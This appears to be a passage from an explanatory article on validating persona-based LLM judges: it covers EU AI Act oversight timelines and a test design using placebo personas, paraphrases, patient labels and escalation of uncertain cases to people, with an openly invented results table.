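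These rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Most high-risk systems in use before the new dates will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and public bodies must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030.

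Article 14 doesn't mention LLM judges or personas. On a plain reading, a judge could help an overseer by flagging unusual outputs, but it could not be the natural person the article requires. A judge also adds another output that the overseer may rely on too much. Many uses of LLM judges, such as ranking chatbots for a benchmark, may not be high-risk, in which case Article 14 would impose no duty.

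### Testing a proposed stand-in

Suppose a company wants a judge with the persona of a patient over 65 to decide whether medical answers are clear. This is a rating task, so the company can test it:

1. Run the judge with no persona.
2. Run it with a placebo persona of about the same length, using details such as a house number and a favourite colour, as Schäfer and colleagues did.
3. Repeat each version with several paraphrases of the prompt, chosen in advance.
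4. Repeat everything on models from several companies, including at least one from a different family than the chatbot.
5. Compare the verdicts with new labels from patients, reported separately for each age group.
6. Send the cases in which the judge is uncertain to people.

Invented results for the patients over 65 show why the placebo matters:

| Version | Average kappa | Range across paraphrases and models |
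|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.48 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Placebo persona | 0.52 | 0.44–0.58 |
| Patient over 65 | 0.53 | 0.43–0.60 |

Without the placebo, the company would credit the persona with a gain of 0.05. The placebo's house number and favourite colour produce most of that gain, and the remaining 0.01 is tiny compared with the effect of wording and model. If the results for younger patients rose by the same amount, the persona would also have added nothing specific to age to the judgments.

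The patients should label the answers only after the company has settled on its prompts, so that it can't pick a prompt to fit their labels. Running three versions, in five paraphrases each, on three models takes 45 runs, or 4,500 verdicts on 100 answers. Those verdicts cost little, but the human labels are expensive. The 100 answers require 1,200 labels if each of four age groups provides three labels per answer. A yes-or-no question may need more than 100 answers, because Omar and colleagues found that their replacement test needs larger samples when only two labels are possible.

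A stricter version of the replacement test has been proposed for cases where variation between people matters. The ordinary test accepts a judge that makes the ratings agree more than human ratings do. The stricter version rejects the judge if the increase in agreement is too large, since the judge may be hiding real disagreement. This version suits demographic personas, which often produce less varied answers than real members of a group.

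The company could send uncertain cases to people by adapting the method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024). In the original method, a judge model rules only when it is confident enough to meet a chosen level of agreement with people, and passes other cases to a stronger model. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while ruling on almost 80% of the cases. At those rates, people would decide about 200 of every 1,000 cases, and the judge could still disagree with people on up to 160 of the 800 it ruled on.

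The company should set the confidence cutoff with the persona in place, because the persona may change how certain the judge appears. For each age group, it should also report how many cases are sent to people and how often the judge is wrong on the rest, since a guarantee that holds only on average could hide a much higher error rate for one group.

A confidence cutoff cannot catch errors that the judge makes confidently, such as a high score for an unsupported claim that matches its training, so people need to check a random sample of the confident rulings too. They can also use the labels from this sample to statistically correct the judge's averages, and they may notice problems that the company never thought to ask about.
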